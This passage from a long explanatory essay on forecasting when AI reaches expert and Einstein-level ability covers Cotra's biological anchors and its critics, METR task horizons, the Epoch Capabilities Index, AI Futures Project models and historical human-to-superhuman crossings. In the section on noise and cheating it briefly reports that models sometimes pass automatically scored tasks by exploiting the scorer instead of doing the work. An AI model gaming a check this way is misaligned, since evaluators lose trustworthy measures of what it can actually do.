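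Yudkowsky also denies that matching the brain's abilities requires at least as much computation as the brain uses. Nerve cells can perform only about a hundred steps in sequence in the time it takes to recognize something, so the brain must do an enormous number of things in parallel. A computer can perform billions of steps one after another, and some problems need far fewer operations in total when done that way. He adds that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the physical minimum for its computation, and he sees no reason to expect its "software" to be close to perfect. In his view, people with enough understanding could build an equally capable mind with less compute, but without that understanding they might achieve nothing even with far more compute than the brain uses.

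Another part of the objection is that the model has so many adjustable inputs that its author's expectations can determine the answer. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project recalls putting his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030. Another careful person can get 2050 from the same spreadsheet, so it can't settle their disagreement. Kokotajlo admits that intuition plays a central role in such models, but says working with this one changed his intuitions rather than the other way round.

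Other critics made more specific versions of this point. According to Alexander, the blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model looked complicated but depended mostly on one or two inputs, chiefly the continued fall in hardware prices, and remarked in passing that its forecast for algorithms came from a single paper on image recognition. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety group Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for how fast prices fall and algorithms improve. Treating those rates as uncertain would have widened the range of likely dates, and might have raised the probability of a date around 2030 above the model's 10%.

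Karnofsky replied in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but values the method for limiting the range of plausible dates. Training a brain-sized model by trial and error is crude and expensive, so if it would work, the date when it becomes affordable is a rough upper limit, because any cleverer method would only make AI arrive sooner. Karnofsky expects developers to reach some of the model's more extreme amounts of compute this century, which he takes as strong evidence that transformative AI is feasible by then.

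This reply keeps the method usable but weakens it as support for a thirty-year forecast, because an upper limit of about thirty years is compatible with a best guess of ten. The limit also holds only if compute is the main obstacle. Karnofsky acknowledges that it may be too hard to set up training that gives a model enough attempts at tasks such as original research, and that models trained with current methods may be unable to learn everything people can, however large they are.

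In Alexander's paraphrase of the debate, Open Philanthropy's side responds to the comparison with Moravec by saying they tried to show that the same method would have pointed to around 2050 in earlier years too, so the date had not kept moving later. Yudkowsky answers that two years before the end of the world, another biological estimate will put AGI thirty years away.

Events since then support parts of both positions. Alexander notes that no new paradigm has replaced the scaling of neural networks, and that progress has been smooth and measurable, as Cotra assumed. But her forecast was wrong about algorithms, one of the two factors that Yudkowsky considered hard to know. Nobody has measured the other, how much compute a transformative model needs, because nobody has built one. The original date of 2052 and the corrected date of 2030 both depend on the same guess about that requirement.

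### The case for 2045 to 2050

Alexander considers a median in the 2050s no longer plausible for AGI. Cotra originally asked when AI would make the economy grow about ten times faster. That is more demanding than AGI, and a date between 2045 and 2050 is easier to defend for it. Growth of 30% a year would need factories, power plants and robots as well as capable AI.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on AI forecasts at Epoch AI before founding the company Mechanize, hold a view close to this. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, they gave dates of 2045 or later, although they expected AI to eventually make the economy double every year or two. They also accept that compute drives progress, so their later dates don't depend on the current approach failing.

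## Extending the trend of recent progress

Compute models depend on a guess about how much computation a transformative system would need. Forecasters can avoid that guess by measuring how fast AI systems' abilities have grown and extending the trend. This requires a measure that stays usable for years, which most AI tests don't provide. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems get nearly everything right and the scores no longer separate them. METR, the non-profit that investigated Anthropic's pace of development, measures tasks by how long they take people to complete, which has no upper limit.

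### How METR measures a task horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. A model's task horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A task that takes that person a day counts as a day long, even if the model finishes it in ten minutes.

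The researchers assembled 170 tasks, nearly all in software. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run about thirty times faster takes eight hours. Professionals with an average of five years' experience made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, except for 21 tasks whose length the researchers had to estimate.

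Each model then tried each task about eight times, and a program scored every attempt as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, so the researchers fitted a falling S-shaped curve to each model's results. In terms of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), the curve is

odds of success = (*h*/*t*)^*β*.

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds of success are 1, or a 50% chance. An 80% chance means odds of 4, so the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*β*). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and a ratio of five corresponds to a *β* of about 0.86. OpenAI's o3, from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. With that *β*, its 80% horizon would be 22 minutes, and it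 would complete a task of just over seven hours about 23% of the time.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. From GPT-2, which came out in 2019 and had a horizon of two seconds, to o3, the horizon doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

### The measurements so far

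METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a revised set of tasks and re-estimated 14 models, which changed individual figures somewhat. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, for example, rose from 4 hours 49 minutes (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*) to 5 hours 20 minutes. In March 2026, a METR correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20%.

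| Model | Release | 50% task horizon | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | after |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | after |

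The doubling time depends on which models go into the fit.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | 207 days |
| 2019 to January 2026, revised tasks | 196 days |
| 2023 to January 2026, revised tasks | 131 days |
| 2024 to January 2026, revised tasks | 89 days |

The three lower rates also date from before the correction. The correction reduced the newest values, so it should raise the 89-day figure somewhat, and most forecasters now use about four months.

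METR's tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, treats values above 16 hours as unreliable with this set of tasks. METR published a harder set on November 20, 2026, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says the new tasks include some that would take people far longer and some that are more open-ended. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models do worse on tasks that require judgment.

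### From sixteen hours to a working year

The horizon has to double about seven times to grow from 16 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours. That takes 28 months if each doubling takes four months and 49 months if each takes seven. Counting from March 2026, when METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, the horizon would reach a working year in July 2028 or April 2030. Reaching it at an 80% success rate would take another nine or sixteen months, because the horizon at that rate is one-fifth as long and needs 2.3 more doublings.

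Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line to a working month of 167 hours and projected that the horizon would reach that length between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would pass a month in about May 2027, before that range begins. Another paper, *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), makes similar projections for a week, a month and a year, leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours. It calls the results an extrapolation that holds if the trend continues, and says they do not forecast when software will replace products that companies now buy.

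An error in the level of the trend line matters much less than an error in its slope, and no plausible error in level would lengthen a forecast from a few years to thirty. If METR's figures were all ten times too high, the horizon would need 3.3 more doublings, which would delay every date by 13 months at the faster rate and 23 months at the slower one.

### What would stretch the trend to decades

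To get a date decades away from this method, a forecaster has to expect the doublings to slow down. Suppose that each takes 30% longer than the one before. If the first takes *d* months, then *n* doublings take

*d* × (1.3^*n* − 1)/0.3 months.

Ten doublings from 16 hours would bring the horizon to about eight working years. The ten doublings take 14 years if the first lasts four months, and 25 years if it lasts seven months. The tenth doubling alone takes three and a half years in the first case and about six in the second.

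| Target | Steady, 4 months | Steady, 7 months | Slowing, from 4 months | Slowing, from 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working year | 2.3 years | 4.1 years | 6 years | 10 years |
| Eight working years | 3.3 years | 5.8 years | 14 years | 25 years |
| A forty-year career | 4.1 years | 7.2 years | 27 years | 47 years |

A thirty-year forecast is therefore compatible with METR's data, but only if progress slows. The slowdown could be steady, if the target is tasks that take well over a year, or it could be sudden. For ten doublings to take thirty years, each would have to take three years, nine times as long as now.

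METR's measurements up to early 2026 show no sign of such a slowdown, and the trend has become steeper since 2024. However, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, expect two causes of progress, training compute and the research workforce, to grow more slowly, which would slow progress unless AI's own contribution to research makes up the difference.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

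Epoch AI avoids saturation by combining many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Examiners use the same principle to compare pupils who sat different exams. If enough pupils sat both exams, their results show how much harder one was, and all the pupils can be placed on the same scale. Epoch AI can therefore drop old benchmarks and add new ones without breaking the series.

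GPT-4 scored 125.8 on this index in March 2023, followed by OpenAI's o1 with 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 with 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra with 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. Its later estimate, with data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress on the public index sped up once, around 2024, and has been fairly steady since.

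At 15 points a year, the best model would score about 227 in September 2030. Nobody can say whether that is above or below the level of a good lawyer, because the index only compares models and benchmarks with each other. If Epoch AI added ten points to every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty, the predicted test results would stay the same, so no particular score inherently represents human ability. Testing people on the same benchmarks would help a little, but a chemist and a programmer would get very different scores.

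How much ability a point represents is just as uncertain. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that a sound scale would work like degrees Celsius, where one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat, and that no measure of AI ability has this property. A higher score is decent evidence that a model is better, but Lewis thinks it can't show how much better, since a small increase in score may correspond to a very large gain in ability or almost none. If he is right, the claim that progress sped up in 2024 depends partly on the choice of scale. METR's hours are easier to interpret, though nobody knows whether going from one hour to two is as big an advance as going from one year to two.

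Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. According to The Indian Express's summary in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's report on the company found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Part of the disagreement with the public index comes from models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate, but that the unreleased models rule out that reading.

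In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew the graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits quite well. A jump brings every later date forward by the same few months, while a lasting rise in the growth rate saves more time the longer the forecast. At 1.9 times the old rate, thirty years of progress would take about sixteen years, and at 1.63 times it would take about eighteen. A year of data from one company is weak evidence for either figure.

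### The AI Futures Project's model

Most trend forecasts predict only when AI will be able to complete tasks of a given length. The AI Futures Project also forecasts a real-world milestone, the "automated coder". It defines this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

In the original version of the model, a forecaster estimates the task horizon an automated coder would need, how fast horizons are doubling now, and whether the doublings will get faster. From these estimates, the model calculates how much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) an automated coder would need. It then projects when effective compute will reach that amount, including the speed-up from AI's help with research.

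Small changes in the inputs have large effects. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. He shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. The second change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

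A plain extrapolation gives a later date than his. If the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was a fifth of its 50% horizon, it was 2.4 hours in February 2026. Reaching 2,000 hours would take 9.7 more doublings, or until about May 2029 at four months each. A median of mid-2028 therefore seems to depend on the doublings getting faster.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that they don't know what task horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or even whether any finite horizon does. They also say that people disagree strongly about whether the trend will accelerate, and that this can lead to vastly different predictions. They therefore added two other ways to set the requirement for an automated coder, based on revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

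They prefer coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they track the uplift minus 1 and estimate how long it takes to double. Suppose AI now makes engineers twice as fast, an automated coder would make them seventeen times as fast, and the doubling time is six months. The uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 16, which takes four doublings, or two years. This method has a natural zero and measures real work, but the current uplift is hard to estimate. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model put their own productivity at around 12 times normal on average, while METR thought the company as a whole was progressing about twice as fast as before.

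The group moved its dates only slightly earlier in its August revision, then much earlier in response to METR's report on Anthropic. In August Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By November 10, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They published quickly and warned of possible modeling errors, but doubted that these would change the main conclusion. The 2027 date assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it describes progress about as fast as companies can manage.

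Sarma and colleagues complain that nobody has independently validated the influential models in this field. Accurate forecasts of benchmark scores don't validate longer-range forecasts either. Lifland's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports on 413 people who had predicted AI results for 2025. They were about right on benchmarks, and their median date for machines better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. Lifland remarks that, naively, this would put the world on track for 2030, but those who expected such machines by then did about as well as those who expected them later, so a year of benchmark results gives little reason to prefer either group's date.

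### Noise, cheating and the human yardstick

METR's set contains few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour figure runs from 5 hours to 66, a range of 3.7 doublings, or about fifteen months of progress at the current rate. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 may be real or a statistical accident. In response to the general worry about measurement error, Kwa and colleagues argue that the slope is more reliable than any one point because errors are similar for all models. An unusually easy set of tasks, for example, raises every score. This argument supports the long trend better than the recent one, which depends on a handful of models near the limit of the test.

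How testers count cheating also affects the result. A model can sometimes pass an automatically scored task by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. Suppose a model passes 60% of sixteen-hour tasks, and a sixth of those passes are cheats. With a *β* of 0.86, its 50% horizon is about 26 hours if the cheats count as successes, 21 hours if the testers discard those attempts, and 16 hours if they count as failures. The choice also changes the doubling time if newer models cheat more often, but not if the share of cheating stays fixed.

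In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR based its human times on a very small and biased sample of people. Most of them had attended one of the world's top hundred universities, and only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded and contributed a time. Leaving out people who gave up makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. As long as the same tasks and times apply to every model, this mostly shifts the trend line up or down. It would bend the line if the bias grew with task length, which is fairly likely because more people give up on long tasks.

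*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyzes METR's public data on 228 tasks and finds that how long a task takes humans is a good guide overall to how difficult it is for AI. The relation has a noticeable kink for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, so the smooth curve is less accurate there.

### Software tests and real work

Witkin's larger complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. A program can score them all, none requires working with other people or AI agents, and few penalize mistakes. In May 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued, for similar reasons, that the trend gave little indication of when AI could replace most workers.

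METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to a wider range of tests, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, though with less reliable data. Horizons differed by more than a hundredfold, from about two minutes for computer use to an hour or more for many reasoning and coding tests. A field that lags software by a hundredfold, or 6.6 doublings, but improves at the same rate would reach each level two to four years later. The delay would be much longer only if that field improved more slowly.

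Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a scarce resource. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy ones. This is the best reply to the objection that the tasks are unrealistic, though all of them were still tidy enough for a program to score.

In the November 2026 tasks, METR asked models to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers judged the designs and found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When every attempt at a task fails, there is no growth rate to extend, so the trend method cannot yet forecast when models will be able to do that kind of work. Developers can train models by trial and error on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. This is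 harder where success is ill-defined or slow to appear, as in choosing a new line of research, a skill that accounts for much of the difference between great scientists and competent ones.

Figures from inside companies allow another check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks unaided.

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
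|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data and similar figures from Google to argue that the METR trend badly overstates what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening.

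METR's formula gives a rough test of his claim. Fitting it to the two rows, using each band's geometric midpoint, puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to METR's recent rate, but the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two bands are far too few for a precise answer, and both 80% figures lie outside the bands, but the calculation supports Naam on reliability and goes against him on the 50% trend.

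A simpler explanation for the low level may be that OpenAI's estimates refer to staff who know the code well. When Kwa and colleagues gave METR's software problems to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and AI performance matched the contractors' times. By that ratio, a task that takes OpenAI's staff 2.2 hours could take an outsider 11 to 40 hours, a range that includes METR's 16.

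### Half right and reliably right

Critics often prefer the 80% horizon because employers would not accept an engineer who failed half the time. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, while its 50% horizon was nearly eleven times longer. The two horizons had previously moved together. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* suggested that noise had inflated the recent 50% values.

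Even an 80% success rate is low for many jobs, and METR can't reliably measure horizons at 95% or above from its data, so estimates at those levels depend on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human, so its success rate halves each time the task length increases by a fixed amount. The table compares his curve with METR's for a model whose 50% horizon is 16 hours.

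| Length of task | METR's curve (*β* = 0.86) | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 96% |
| 8 hours | 64% | 71% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 31% | 18% |
| 167 hours | 12% | under 0.1% |

The two curves are hard to tell apart within the range that METR can test well. But for a month-long project, the model has a reasonable chance of success under one curve if it tries several times, and almost none under the other.

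How much reliability matters depends on how easy it is to check the results. One success in fifty may be enough for proofs or programs, since a wrong proof or a program that fails its tests is easy to discard, but it would not be enough for surgery or bridge design. Lewis observes that any success rate would be transformative for something like a scientific breakthrough.

### The length of a career

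Even a perfect measurement would not settle what length of task a model must handle to count as an expert. An engineer's year consists largely of jobs that take a few days or less, connected by plans and notes. If the year's work is no more than that, a model that reliably does week-long tasks and keeps good records could do it, and the target is only a few doublings in task length away.

But people also learn on the job. The professionals METR timed knew their field but had never seen the particular project, so the task horizon leaves out most of what an employee learns in ten years about a firm's code, customers and past mistakes. A model could pass a 2,000-hour test of separate projects and still lack that knowledge, in which case no point on METR's line corresponds to an experienced professional.

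Hours may not be a suitable measure of Einstein-level work. Einstein took about eight years, from 1907 to 1915, to arrive at general relativity, and 16 hours would have to double ten times to reach eight working years. But METR's hours are the time a typical skilled person who eventually succeeds needs for a task, and most physicists of 1907 would not have found the theory however long they worked.

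## From competent to Einstein-level: how long the last stretch takes

To predict when Einstein-level AI will arrive, a forecaster who expects expert-level AI in 2030 must also estimate how long machines will take to get from the level of good professionals to that of the very best scientists. If that takes a year or two, Einstein-level AI arrives in 2031 or 2032. For it to arrive thirty years from 2026, that last stretch would have to take about twenty-six years. Its length depends on how far apart good and great scientists are in ability, and on how fast machines are improving when they reach the level of good professionals.

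### How wide the human range is

In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* (Read the Sequences), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people picture intelligence on too short a scale. The everyday scale runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein because the minds people meet fall within that range. On a scale that starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee and continues far beyond humans, the two are almost at the same point. They have the same brain structures and perhaps some minor genetic differences, but both differ far more in design from a chimpanzee.

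Nick Bostrom argued in a 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (transcribed on Amara), that AI would cover this last stretch very quickly. He expected it to take many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach that of a chimpanzee, and more again to reach that of the "village idiot", but only moments after that to surpass the physicist Ed Witten.

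The argument assumes that because human brains are similar, engineers need little extra work to get from a poor one to a great one. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects this assumption, and *The range of human intelligence*, also from AI Impacts, explains why. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people would differ in ability even if the best brain were very hard to improve. Breaking a random part makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design. Even a dead brain can have much the same structure as a living one, so similar structure doesn't imply similar ability.

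AI Impacts accepts that this weakens both sides. If people would differ anyway, their differences are little evidence of how fast AI will progress.

Direct measurements of human ability also conflict. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, who found that a laboratory's top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as its least productive. In one year of the Putnam mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. But a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* cites a 1935 study by David Wechsler, which compared the best and worst of a thousand people on abilities with a natural unit. The best were surprisingly often only two or three times better.

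Both findings could be right if research output depends on several abilities multiplied together. Someone who is 1.5 times better than a colleague at each of six necessary skills would produce about eleven times as much (1.5⁶). A machine that improved steadily at all six would pass quickly from ordinary to exceptional output, but a machine that could hardly do one of them would produce little, however good it was at the other five.

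Scott Alexander considered a wider range in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). He imagined a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If a project takes five years to reach 20 and continues at the same rate, it needs another twenty years to reach 100 and twenty-five more to reach 200. That last interval is close to the twenty-six years a thirty-year forecast requires. But Alexander saw a reason to doubt that the rate would stay steady. Evolution would have had to produce this large rise in ability in a short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design exists.

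### How long machines took in games and image recognition

AI Impacts collected cases in which machines went from beginner level to the level of the best people. The dates in the table come from its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), and companion pages on English draughts and ImageNet image recognition. For StarCraft, AI Impacts gives only a rough duration for reaching high professional level.

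| Field | Beginner level | Level of the best people | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| English draughts (checkers) | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | – | – | about 20 |
| Image recognition | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Some of these endpoints are uncertain. In draughts, the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew because of cancer, so it took the title without beating him. In image recognition, the "beginners" were five people who tried the task casually, and the "best" was the better of two people who had trained for it. Few people practice sorting pictures into a thousand categories, so nobody knows how well a gifted person could do after years of training.

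Most of the durations also cover much more than the stretch from competent to best. Chess ratings make it possible to estimate that part separately. In the Elo system, a player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect to score

1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400))

per game, counting a draw as half a point. Beginners are rated about 800 and professionals about 2200, and the human record is 2882. The first complete chess program played at about 800 in 1957, and in 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902. AI Impacts uses that date instead of 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, because winning one match doesn't prove that a machine is the stronger player overall.

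The programs gained 2,102 points in 49 years, or about 43 a year. At that average rate, getting from professional level, 2200, to 2902 would take about sixteen years. Programs improved at least as fast after passing the best humans, and by 2020 the highest-rated one had reached 3558, a gain of about 47 points a year since 2006. A professional rated 2200 could expect to score about 2% against the human record holder, who could expect about the same against the 2020 program. This comparison between humans and programs is loose, because programs earn their ratings largely by playing one another.

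In Go, the last stretch was far shorter. According to Slate Star Codex, no program had ever beaten a professional in an even game as of September 2015. The following March, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players in the world, four games to one. Grace prefers to date superhuman play to 2017, after AlphaGo had beaten the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, and a newer version had won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat him. By either date, the step from professional to champion took at most about two years, after decades of slower progress through the amateur ranks.

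Progress in draughts was slower. In 1962 a program beat a player who won the Connecticut championship four years later, but no machine matched Tinsley until 1994. AI Impacts estimates that IBM's Watson took two or three years to get from the lower end of champion level on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* to beating the best human player.

These cases show that the last stretch doesn't generally take only days or weeks. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long machines would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein. But the cases don't show that the last stretch is generally long either, since it ranged from months in Go to about three decades in draughts.

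### Fourteen months in mathematics

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems. Its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Epoch AI released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

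The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and revised the set in between. But the errors can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to score correctly, a score of 5% on the whole tier would have been only about 9% on the sound problems.

Tier 4 also has no human scale like the one in chess. A mathematician who could solve the problems in her own specialty might be unable to start on most of the others, so scores of 5% and 97.6% do not correspond to "competent" and "Einstein". Every problem also has a definite answer that its author already knew. For problems of that kind, in a subject people associate with genius, the rise from 5% to 97.6% is the fastest crossing described here.

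### Why the speeds differ

Early chess programs relied heavily on examining as many sequences of moves as possible, and a commenter at Slate Star Codex explained why this made them improve slowly. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the work by about 35. If computers double in speed every two years, they need about ten years to become fast enough for that extra move. Good programs shorten the wait by skipping most of the hopeless moves, but exponential growth in computing power still produces only a steady increase in how far ahead they can look. AlphaGo had learned which moves were worth examining and could ignore most of the rest.

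Today's developers also increase their resources much faster. Suppose chess programs improved only because hardware doubled in speed every two years. The sixteen years from professional to champion would then represent about a 250-fold increase in compute, and the whole 49 years about a 24-million-fold increase. Epoch AI estimates that effective compute for the largest models grew 10.7-fold a year from 2020 to 2025. At that rate, a 250-fold increase takes a little over two years and a 24-million-fold increase takes about seven.

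Chess programs also improved through better software. If software contributed as much as hardware, the times double to about five and fourteen years. If growth also slowed to the 2.4-fold a year that Cotra assumed after 2025, the step from professional to champion would take about thirteen years, even with the software included. All these figures assume that extra compute moves a machine through the range of scientific ability as it did through the range of chess ability, which nobody has established. But they suggest that the decades in the table are a poor guide to how long it would take now.

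How long the last stretch takes also depends on how models are trained. Language models first learn from text that people wrote, and most subjects have plenty of competent writing. The best scientists left much less, and their papers rarely record the false starts and hunches that led to a discovery. A model can therefore reach ordinary competence quickly by imitation, but may then need another way to improve. In mathematics and programming it can learn from automatic checks of its answers, but no such check exists for a new theory in biology or history.

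Alexander suggests that a machine may also appear to stay within the human range for years because it is superhuman at some parts of a task and poor at others. In 2017 he thought self-driving cars had better reflexes than people but handled icy roads and stray animals worse. If every part is necessary, the time to reach the top of the human range depends on the part that improves most slowly.

The choice of cases probably makes the historical crossings look slower than they generally were. Another commenter at Slate Star Codex pointed out that people hold contests between humans and machines only where both have a chance, which excludes tasks like filling in spreadsheets. AI Impacts acknowledges that most of its examples are board games and that it had not studied arithmetic, where machines passed the best people almost as soon as they could do the task.

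### Original theory

Einstein and Oppenheimer represent different abilities. Einstein's most famous achievement was original theory, and a machine could be good at research without being able to produce that. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argues that models answer questions well but do not come up with the new questions that change a field. If he is right, a higher score on FrontierMath brings a machine no closer to Einstein's ability, because someone else wrote the questions.

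Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed testing for this ability by giving a system only the knowledge that physicists had before relativity and seeing whether it arrives at the theory. Success would be very strong evidence, but failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1905 than today's models train on, and the model might simply have had too little to learn from. The testers would also have to exclude every later text that hints at the answer and avoid hinting at it in their instructions. Asking for a theory in which the speed of light is the same for every observer, for example, would give away much of what Einstein had to notice for himself.

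A more practical test is whether models can predict which discoveries will be made. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 4,760 scientific advances in eight disciplines, published between January 2024 and March 2026. The researchers turned these into questions for six models and compared the models' answers on advances published after each model's training data ended.

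The models were good at recognizing how a result might come about. Given four possible technical approaches, GPT-5.4 chose the right one 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But when asked whether a stated advance would happen by a certain date, no model was right more than 53% of the time, and answering "no" to every question would have scored 57%. When GPT-5.4 had to propose its own approaches, they scored only 3.3 out of 10 for resemblance to the one that succeeded, though graders scored them higher for feasibility.

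One question concerned a new kind of opioid that would relieve pain better without further slowing the breathing of mice. GPT-5.4 predicted that researchers would not demonstrate this effect by December 2025 and, when asked for a date, predicted November 2029. Researchers published the result in December 2025. All six models tended to expect advances later than they came.

These results give limited support to part of Wolf's argument, since choosing a research question requires a sense of what is within reach. However, many of the yes-or-no questions concern very specific findings, and a good scientist might also do badly on them. The models also had to predict what other people would achieve, which differs from seeing a question that everyone has missed. Einstein might not have been much better than his colleagues at predicting the next year's findings. Several of the six models, such as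 GPT-4o, were already old in 2026.

### Breadth and the direction of a project

J. Robert Oppenheimer contributed to theoretical physics, but he is famous for directing the Los Alamos laboratory from 1943 to 1945. He had to understand chemistry, metallurgy, explosives and nuclear physics well enough to choose between competing designs, and to keep thousands of people working toward the same goal. A single AI model can already answer expert questions in more fields than any person can master, but the evidence that AI can direct research for months or years is much weaker.

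Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested a small part of this ability in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. The papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. The researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

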